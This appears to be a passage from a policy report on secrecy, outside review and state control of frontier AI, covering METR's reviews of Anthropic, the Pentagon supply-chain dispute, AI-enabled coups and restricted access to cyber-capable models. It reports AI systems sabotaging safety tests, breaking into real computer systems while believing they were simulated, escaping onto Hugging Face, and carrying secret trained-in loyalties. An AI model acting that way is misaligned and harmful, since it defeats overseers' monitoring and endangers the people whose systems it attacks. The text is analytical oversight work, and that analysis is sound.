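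The directive defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and it explicitly distinguishes this from proprietary research. It therefore protects academics from the government but gives the public no claim on what a firm discovers. The definition excluded little basic science in 1985, but it now excludes most research on frontier AI, which takes place inside companies that have largely stopped publishing their methods.

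### Models that only their developers use

The newer objection to secret research is that the models themselves could cause harm. A developer may use a model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Its staff have the model write code and run experiments, sometimes without the safeguards customers get and close to the systems that hold the company's weights. A badly behaved model in that position could sabotage safety tests, or help build a successor with the same faults, before any outsider knew it existed. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included one the company never meant to release.

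Public use also provides evidence about a model's safety. In March 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR would have been less confident in its conclusions if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents (METR, 2026). This evidence is not available for a model that only its developer can use.

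The law requires little of developers here. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest ones to send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, but not to admit outside testers. Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI regulation, complained that the compliance framework Anthropic adopted alongside its main safety policy contains no binding provisions on internal use. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

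Outside testing can depend on politics too. For a time in 2026, the US government asked American laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. It dropped the request in October, according to *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026).

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's dealings with METR are the best-documented attempt to let outsiders check a secret model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had on 15 July. The most capable was an internal model called Model 2, which was slightly better overall than Mythos 5. Anthropic argued that misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It said that the models probably could not carry out complex plans unnoticed, that its tests had found no severe hidden misalignment,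 and that its monitoring would probably catch much of the harm that occurred.

In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

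This result complicates both proposals. METR's best estimate was that the risk was low, so secret use of Model 2 had probably not endangered anyone. But a reader of the public report would have overestimated the monitoring, and the main reason for reassurance will disappear as models become more capable.

The terms of the review were also restrictive. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it could assess only what the company had chosen to write down. Anthropic could also veto publication of the review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

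Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the evidence and report their conclusions.

The fuller access led to two publications on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) deals with the danger that AI might speed up AI research too much for anyone to manage. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looks at how much AI was speeding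 up the company's work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers".

So METR could publish all of its findings in October, when it saw little, but much less in November, when it saw much more. It could still disclose that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and describe most of that evidence in general terms. Readers learn what a better-informed judge concluded, but they cannot check the reasoning. Aschenbrenner would approve of the cuts, since he wanted to keep facts about how a laboratory speeds up its research from China. The same facts would also help the public decide whether the research is going too fast.

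Preparing for outside scrutiny has already led Anthropic to find an incident it had missed. In July 2026, the company searched about 141,000 records of security tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems while believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, which came to light in August while staff were assembling records to share with METR. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

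METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that competitors will submit to the same kind of scrutiny. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in this pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. But participation was voluntary, so a company with something to hide could decline.

### Three measurements of what restrictions cost

Economists have compared restricted knowledge with similar knowledge that was open to measure how much later work the restrictions prevented. None of their cases involves AI, for which no such comparison exists yet.

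*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Daniel Gross, 2023) examines the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office put on more than 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, many in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the application and forbade the inventor to disclose the invention or file abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. Gross compared inventions and firms that had received orders with others that had not, and found that secrecy reduced later inventions that built on the restricted ones and held back commercial use. The affected firms also moved their patenting into other fields and were still avoiding the restricted fields in 1960. But the orders apparently did keep sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

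Heidi Williams (2013) studied genes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*. Celera, a private company, raced the publicly funded Human Genome Project to sequence human DNA. Academics could look at Celera's data for free but could not share it, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on it had to negotiate a licence. Celera lost control over each gene when the public project sequenced and published it, and by 2003 the project had published them all.

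In 2001, about 1,700 genes were available only in Celera's version. Williams compared these genes with ones that were already public, and also tracked individual genes before and after they became public. Celera's terms reduced later research and the development of diagnostic tests by about 20% to 30%. The terms lasted two years at most, but the gap between the two groups of genes remained at the end of the decade.

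In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer (2020) studied the opposite change, the opening of restricted technology. In January 1956, the Bell telephone company settled a government lawsuit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents for free. The study compared them with other patents of the same age and field that had attracted similar attention before the settlement. Over the next five years, other companies' patents cited Bell's about 17% more than they otherwise would have. The whole increase came from outside telecommunications, and free licensing made no measurable difference within that industry, where Bell still controlled the equipment market.

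### How far the findings carry over to AI

These cases correspond to different restrictions on AI. The secrecy orders Gross studied are closest to classification, although each covered a single invention, whereas a classified laboratory would hide a whole line of research. Celera's terms look more like hosted access, since outsiders could use the data but not freely share or build on them. If those fairly mild terms led researchers to choose other genes, closed models may well lead academics to study models they can download instead.

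Bell's case is the furthest from secrecy, because a patent is a public document. Before 1956, anyone could already read how Bell's inventions worked, and the settlement gave them permission to use those inventions. The case is therefore better evidence about licences for published models than about publishing secret methods. The lack of any effect within telecommunications also suggests a limit for AI, since a published training method is of little use to someone who cannot get the chips to apply it.

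Even among genes, the effect depended on the kind of restriction. Bhaven Sampat and Williams (2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications, and found that patents had no important effect on later research. One possible explanation is that a patent publishes the discovery, while Celera's contracts limited who could work with the data. If so, restricting access to data or methods hinders later research more than owning them but publishing them.

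AI also moves faster, since two years was a short time in genetics but covers several generations of AI models. A restriction might do less lasting damage in AI because rivals rediscover a method within months, as DeepSeek did, or more damage because so much gets built in those months. The three studies are not enough to determine which.

These studies also leave out two things that a government would need to know. Each looks at knowledge that already existed, so none shows whether Celera would have sequenced the genes, or whether a company would train a frontier model, without the prospect of controlling the result. And they count all later work as a benefit. A 25% fall in research on a disease gene is a loss, but the same fall in research on making viruses more contagious might be the purpose of the restriction.

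That makes the subject of the research more important than the average harm from secrecy. A method for training stronger models helps every competitor, including hostile ones, so a firm or a state has a plausible reason to guard it. A test that catches a model deceiving its users mainly helps people who want safer models, and keeping it secret would leave other developers to repeat old mistakes. The difficult cases, such as METR's redactions, lie between these. Evidence of how quickly AI is speeding up a laboratory's research is a safety finding, but competitors may also learn from it how to do the same.

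## Whether the state should command frontier AI

Even if a company keeps a frontier model's secrets safe, a government may want to decide how the model is used. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) use Claude for every lawful purpose. The department declared the company a risk to national security, and Anthropic sued. The dispute led commentators to argue more broadly that if AI is as powerful as nuclear weapons, no state can let a private firm set terms for its use.

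### The contract and its two limits

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Military users had looser terms than the public and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which weapons attack people without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce either limit.

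That autumn the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI can do with surveillance. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts have time to study only a small share of these records, but a model could use them to profile almost everyone.

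On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from defence work. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government compel companies to fill defence orders, to obtain Claude without the limits. He was thus threatening to treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

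Amodei refused on 26 February, while accepting that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation on social media and banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for the designation, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

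### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March. As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, one designation relied on section 3252, a military procurement law, and the other on section 4713, which covers federal purchasing more widely. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first in San Francisco. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled on the second by two votes to one.

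| Question | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a supply-chain risk? | An adversary who may sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work, whatever the motive |
| Why did the department act? | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, because the department needed to move quickly and heard its objections later |
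| Result | Struck down the section 3252 designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Left the section 4713 designation in force |

The courts disagreed most sharply about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree to* (2026) reprints Judge Gregory Katsas's reasoning for the majority. Katsas reasoned that the department gave Anthropic a contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the department kept negotiating after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* in January. The department acted against the company only when the talks failed.

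Lin relied on the memorandum in which Michael gave the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason for calling it a risk. She also noted that the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. Katsas's timeline is good evidence that the refusal triggered the break, but it does not explain why the department tried to stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to defence.

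The courts also considered how much control a developer keeps after delivery. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model running on the department's systems. The department then shifted its argument to future versions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority accepted this argument, because Anthropic shapes each new version through training and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

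That is real influence, and tests before deployment might not reveal everything a developer has trained into a model. But every AI company has the same influence, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the 2018 law was about subversive and deceptive acts and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

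On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, objecting that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November.

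The Pentagon moved to replace Claude in classified work without waiting for the courts. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the replacement was nearly complete and that the Pentagon had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

### The argument from the bomb

Extending his comparison of Anthropic with a private maker of nuclear weapons, Thompson wrote that if such a company tried to dictate terms to the military, the United States would have every incentive to destroy it. An AI of similar importance, he argued, would give its maker a power base to rival the state. *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Noah Smith's essay on the dispute, quotes Thompson's conclusion that Anthropic must accept a subservient position and leave decisions about the use of its models to Congress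 and the president. Otherwise, he wrote, the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson called his argument descriptive, and most of it is a prediction about what will happen if AI models come to rival the military, which he accepted current models do not. But he also wrote that an independent power structure of this kind "simply isn't tolerable", and objected that nobody had elected Amodei. Those are reasons why a state should take control, and they need a separate defence, because a government might well crush a company that threatened its power and still be wrong to do it.

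Smith goes beyond the prediction and advises AI companies to submit to the state, because he thinks their only alternative is to try to overthrow it. He calls Amodei a friend and dislikes Hegseth's methods, but he thinks a state cannot function without a monopoly on the use of force. If a private militia could defeat the army, the government could no longer enforce its laws or protect its citizens. By the same reasoning, a chief executive whose company alone controlled an obedient superintelligence would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies had one, their leaders would be warlords.

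*AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), makes the same argument through a story. In the story, set in 1945, the bomb belongs to the McBombalds Corporation, a private company that sells fast food and weapons. Its chief, J. Robert Oppenheimer, tells President Truman that he has two bombs ready but is not comfortable with dropping them on cities. He offers one with a kill switch that disarms it over populated areas. McBombalds will keep its own arsenal and the ability to disable the switch.

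The essay admits that Truman's best response is not obvious. It concludes that someone will end up controlling a technology this dangerous, and that critics of government control must explain why anyone else deserves that power more. This is a fair demand, but supporters of government control must equally explain why the government deserves the power more than others do.

### Three routes to a government project

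In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, even without a quarrel, because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence safely. He thought the laboratories might agree to merge their work under a government contract, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin build aircraft for the Pentagon. He did not expect the government simply to seize the laboratories. He also favored such a project because he trusted the constitutional chain of command more than the judgment of a few executives.

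The journalist Spencer Ackerman, a long-standing critic of American security agencies, makes a left-wing case for nationalisation. Public ownership can appeal both to people who want to take profits and decisions away from billionaires and to people who want a stronger military. The two groups may agree on taking over the companies, then fight over who should run them. Pentagon ownership would do little for those who want AI to serve the public.

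Some in the industry fear that companies will bring nationalisation on themselves. Smith quotes Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, who warned that Silicon Valley will provoke nationalisation if it takes away white-collar jobs and also refuses the military.

The United States has nationalised private industry before. In December 1917 President Wilson took over the railways to support the war effort, and the government ran them until 1920 while paying their owners. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize the steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A president who wanted to own an AI company outright would probably need a statute too. Buying from the company, regulating it or threatening its other customers is much easier.

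### Why Anthropic is not McBombalds

Unlike McBombalds, which is the only company with a bomb, Anthropic had competitors. Hegseth told Amodei that the department could choose from many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close military relationships with Google and xAI as well. A company has no veto over a customer's decisions if the customer can go elsewhere. This would change if one developer pulled far ahead of the rest, and the argument for state command would be much stronger.

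The kill switch comparison does not fit either, because Anthropic's limits were promises in a contract, which the department could have broken without Anthropic knowing. Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, still argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling in Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department* (Thayer, 2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty in operations when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Soldiers do need to know in advance whether their tools will work, but the department can meet that need by refusing to buy tools with conditions attached.

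The state's monopoly of force also covers less than Smith suggests. The sociologist Max Weber, who made the idea famous in 1919, defined the state by its successful claim to the monopoly of the *legitimate* use of physical force. States can keep that monopoly without owning every weapons factory. Private companies build America's fighter jets, but the government controls who flies them, who may buy them and whom they attack.

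Smith could reply that a jet maker has no pilots, while an AI company with enough computing power could use its own AI agents against the government. This is the best reason to treat AI developers differently from ordinary defence contractors. It supports inspecting what developers do with their most capable models and passing laws that forbid private cyberattacks or robot armies, but it does not show that the army should decide how hospitals or schools use AI.

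### AI as industrialisation

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel rejects the weapon comparison altogether. He thinks that AI resembles industrialisation, a process that changes every part of an economy, and that governments should regulate AI's destructive uses one at a time. Industrialisation gave armies machine guns, poison gas and bombers. Governments restricted particular products and uses without needing to decide who should command industrialisation as a whole.

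Patel's approach fits most of what people do with Claude, and it gives a regulator something definite to forbid, such as helping to make a virus. It works less well if one model can do everything. A tractor factory needs new tools and months of work before it can make tanks, so officials have time to notice. A hosted model can switch from designing tractors to designing weapons between requests. The approach therefore needs controls inside the model or on the developer's servers, and an "all lawful uses" clause may remove those controls for government customers.

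It also assumes that the legislature will forbid the destructive uses before anyone relies on them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a later secretary can rewrite it. If Congress limited autonomous weapons and bulk surveillance by law, "all lawful uses" would exclude whatever it prohibited, and no company would have to insist on those limits in a contract. Anthropic would lose its say over the limits, but they would protect the public more reliably.

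### Declining a contract and coercing a firm

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in Trump's White House in 2025, accepts part of the government's complaint. In passages that Smith quotes, he agrees that it does not sound right for private companies to limit the military's use of technology, and says that the Pentagon probably should not have agreed to such terms. But he thinks a reasonable government would have cancelled the contract and announced that it would not accept similar terms again. He objects that Hegseth instead tried to ruin the company's business with others, which showed every American firm that it could keep its property only on the government's terms.

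*Amicus Brief in Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Hwang, 2026) describes a brief that Ball and Patel signed. The brief acknowledged that Congress had given the department substantial power over supply-chain risks, but supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. At the D.C. Circuit hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could simply not buy a model that did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

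Almost everyone in the dispute accepts this. Lin wrote that the department may choose its own supplier, Katsas wrote that the First Amendment did not oblige it to keep a contract it considered dangerous, and Thayer agreed that a company may decline the government's business. They disagree about how much pressure the government may apply after a company declines. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Few companies could refuse a demand backed by a threat of that size, so a government that can make such threats freely does not need to nationalise a company to get what it demands.

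Thompson could answer that Ball's rule works only while there are other suppliers. If one company's model were the only defence against a rival state's AI, the government could not safely walk away. It would then do better to use the Defense Production Act, which openly treats the company as necessary, than to falsely accuse the company of sabotage. Whether the Act would let a president force a developer to retrain a model remains untested.

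### Sole authority over nuclear weapons

Gibbons compared AI executives with the president and noted that nuclear command also rests on one person, who does not need the agreement of Congress, the cabinet or the military. This complicates the usual argument for state command, which contrasts an unelected executive with an elected government. The two-person rules apply to the officers who handle and launch the weapons, who confirm that an order is genuine but do not decide whether it is wise.

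The president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike began as a restraint. On 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his express authority, which took the decision away from commanders in the Pacific. Later, the main reason for letting the president decide alone was that missiles could arrive within half an hour. The Air Force discharged Major Harold Hering, who was training for missile duty, after he asked in 1973 how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president.

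Officers can refuse an illegal order, as a former head of American nuclear forces told the Senate in 2017, but nobody knows how many would. The nuclear precedent therefore provides strong civilian control over generals but very weak control over the civilian at the top. A state that copied this system for AI would replace several unelected executives with one elected leader. Voters could remove that leader at the next election, unless the leader had used AI to interfere with it.

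AI would also give a leader more everyday power than nuclear weapons do. A president could use AI, but not nuclear weapons, to read citizens' messages, find a journalist's source or draft thousands of prosecutions. A nuclear explosion is also visible to the world, whereas a government could use AI for surveillance for years before the public learned of it.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Anyone who seizes power illegally has always needed help. Soldiers have to occupy buildings, officials have to process orders, and technicians have to keep the power and the telephones on. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought studied what happens when AI can do that work in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three dangers:

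- A leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the leader personally, and no longer has to persuade anyone.
- Someone builds a secret loyalty into a model during training. The model behaves normally in tests, spreads through the army and government, and may pass the loyalty on to the models it helps to build.
- A few people get sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design, and gain a decisive advantage before others can respond.

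A small calculation illustrates the first danger. Suppose that an illegal plan needs *k* people, each of whom has the same chance *q* of refusing, and that one refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently:

*Chance that the plan goes ahead = (1 − q)^k*

If a leader's plan needs the consent of all 100 people involved, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the plan has a 0.6% chance of going ahead. If AI reduces the number of people to ten, the chance rises to 60%. These percentages are only illustrative, because real people copy one another and a plan can survive a few refusals, but the number of people whose consent a leader needs still matters a great deal.

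AI systems could restore the check if developers trained them to refuse. But copies of one model will probably all refuse or all obey, so the outcome depends on who trained the model and who can retrain it. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to agree that AI systems should follow the law and reject orders to help with a coup. They also want independent experts to examine models for secret loyalties, and several institutions to have access to the most powerful capabilities.

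Anthropic's two limits cover watching the population and using force against it, the jobs for which repressive governments have historically needed the most people. That is a better justification for the company's position than the personal judgment of its chief executive. But the Pentagon replaced Anthropic within months, which shows how little one company can do. The same research also counts AI executives among the possible plotters. They control the training of every model they sell, so they are better placed than most politicians to insert a secret loyalty.

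### One project or several

Aschenbrenner's project would merge the leading laboratories. The main arguments for a merger are about speed and security. American companies race one another, and each may cut short its safety tests for fear that a competitor will release first. A single project would end that race and would have one set of secrets to guard instead of several. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 41%, compared with 10% for a single laboratory with the same security.

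The advantage is smaller than these figures suggest, because a merged project would be a more tempting target, and a spy who got in would obtain everything the five laboratories had known separately. The race with China would continue and might get worse, since Beijing would almost certainly recognize a national AI project as a government effort rather than a commercial one.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively concluded that centralising Western AGI development would be a mistake. They were unsure whether it would reduce racing or improve security overall, but thought it would clearly concentrate power. A single project would have no domestic competitor to compare it with, and its leaders could build a large lead over everyone else.

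Nuclear history offers some support for having more than one state laboratory. In 1952 the American government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, in California, partly because critics thought Los Alamos had become too cautious about the hydrogen bomb. The two laboratories competed for work and still review each other's warhead designs. The state owned both, so public ownership does not require a single project. But competition also produced more kinds of warhead than the country needed, which suggests that rival laboratories may not restrain each other.

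The best number of developers depends on which danger is worse. If the main threat is a terrorist who steals or misuses a model, fewer developers are easier to guard. If the main threat is the people in charge of the model, several developers are safer, because each can expose or resist the others. This works only if the developers are roughly equal in strength, and the balance of power Zuckerberg hopes for depends on a similar condition.

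### Who could stop the holder

Any owner of frontier AI might misuse it, so it makes sense to compare forms of ownership by who could intervene.

| Arrangement | Who commands the model | Who could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| Military project | The president, through the chain of command | Congress and the courts, if they find out, and staff who refuse orders |
| Civilian public agency | Commissioners or an agency head | The same, with more protection if the president cannot dismiss the commissioners at will |
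| Licensed private firms | Each company's board and chief executive | A regulator, the courts, competitors and large customers |
| International project | A board of member states | Other members, unless the host country seizes the site |

A military project is the easiest kind for the state to command, but it is also the hardest to check, because secrecy laws would prevent most of its staff from telling the public about abuses and its director could not take the president to court over a policy disagreement.

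Transferring the project to a civilian agency, as Congress did with the bomb in 1946, would keep generals from running it, but secrecy could still hide misconduct. In April 1947 an official of that agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, told colleagues not to release documents that discussed experiments on people and might alarm the public or lead to lawsuits. Doctors working for the bomb programme had injected hospital patients with plutonium without their informed consent. The full details did not become public until the 1990s.

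Licensed private firms have the most outside checks, because the state can punish a company and the company can sue the state. Anthropic won one of its two cases, forced officials to produce their reasons and kept selling Claude to other customers throughout. The arrangement fails if a company controls its regulator or if the government can ruin any company that disobeys. A licence should therefore state in advance the grounds for revoking it, and an independent court should be able to review any revocation quickly.

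An international project would have the widest membership, but a country hosting its machines could deny the other members access. Iran acquired an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, a uranium enrichment company based in France, in the 1970s. Its revolutionary government cancelled the contract for the plant's uranium in 1979, and when it later changed its mind, France refused to deliver any. Members of an AI project could reduce this risk by placing data centres in several countries and requiring more than one of them to approve each use. These safeguards would slow the project, and each member would have to trust that no other was building a faster one at home.

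### Commanding the army's AI

Control of military AI is a separate issue from control of AI in general, though people on both sides of the Anthropic dispute often treat them as one. An elected government has a good claim to decide which tools its soldiers use and which targets they attack. It can do so without owning the companies that supply everyone else, by training its own models, hiring a willing company or refusing any product that comes with conditions.

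A government also has good grounds to stop private firms from endangering the public, whether or not the military is a customer. This is ordinary regulation, and it should bind public laboratories as well. Commanding the whole technology is much harder to justify, because it would put a tool that most people use for work and study under officials whose main concern is national security, and would remove the companies, courts and competitors that could resist those officials.

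Smith and Thompson may be right that no government would tolerate a company with more power than its army. But their argument depends on when a company comes close to having that much power, and neither gives a test for it. Congress could set one before the next dispute. It could decide, for example, what an AI system must be able to do before the state may take control of it, who must confirm that it can, and when the control ends. Without such a rule, a future secretary could again give a company three days to agree.

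## How access to the strongest models is rationed in practice

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its best model from the public and chose who could use it, although no law required it to do so. Two months later, the US government intervened, and Anthropic had to switch off the model's successors for all customers worldwide.

### Project Glasswing

Claude Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and turning them into attacks. Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives three examples. The model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers,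 to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

The software maintainers had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic described them. For many flaws that were still unfixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. The hash keeps the flaw secret but lets Anthropic prove later what it knew at the time.

Anthropic did not plan to release this model to the public. It gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code. Anthropic committed to provide up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

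By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The announcement gives no total for repairs, although Anthropic describes checking, reporting and fixing the flaws as the bottleneck. CyberScoop reports that users of Claude Security, a separate Anthropic product that ran on the public model Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Attackers can still exploit flaws that have been found but not fixed, so the 10,000 figure is a better measure of the model's skill than of the protection the public gained.

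On the same day, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access.

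Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Its roughly 200 partners were at most 0.1% of that number.

### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same model with different safeguards, mainly classifiers that read a conversation in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which a defender might also want to do. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably innocent. When they block a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead.

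With the margin in place, someone who tricks the classifiers slightly should reach only harmless material. But innocent users pay for it, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter stops 99% of harmful requests and 1% of innocent ones. Out of a million requests:

*Harmful requests stopped = 100 × 0.99 = 99*

*Innocent requests stopped = 999,900 × 0.01 = about 10,000*

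At these invented rates, about 99% of the requests the filter stops are innocent, which shows why even an accurate filter annoys many people. Vetting customers reduces the problem because a developer can let ambiguous requests through when it knows they come from a security firm.

In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to scan code for business customers of Claude Security, without giving them access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model directly. Customers received a list of flaws with suggested patches, but they could not ask the model to write an attack. This protection is incomplete, since a list of flaws in widely used open-source code could also help an attacker.

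On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its vetting scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, into three tiers. Security teams apply for the level of access that suits their work, and Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access tier. Liu, a programmer who applied, describes a parallel programme for the life sciences in *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1* and notes that vetted individuals could qualify as well as organisations. The price has also fallen to about a third of that of Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

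### OpenAI, Google and the firms left out

OpenAI has a similar two-tier system. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, it vets security researchers and organisations, then gives them a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for finding bugs, studying malware and analysing attacks. Google had also limited Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users when the testing firm Artificial Analysis put it at the top of its general ranking in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

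Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms had good reason to lobby, because they now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the launch partners, which put rival security firms at a disadvantage that they could not remove by hiring better engineers. The April announcement gave open-source maintainers a way to apply for access, but it gave other firms no way to apply or to challenge a refusal.

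Selective access also benefits developers commercially, because they can charge for their most capable models while keeping them from people they do not trust. This gives them a reason to describe a model as too dangerous for general sale. The danger can still be real, as the flaws in OpenBSD and Linux were, but the incentive is a reason to want someone other than the developer to check such claims.

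### The order of 12 June 2026

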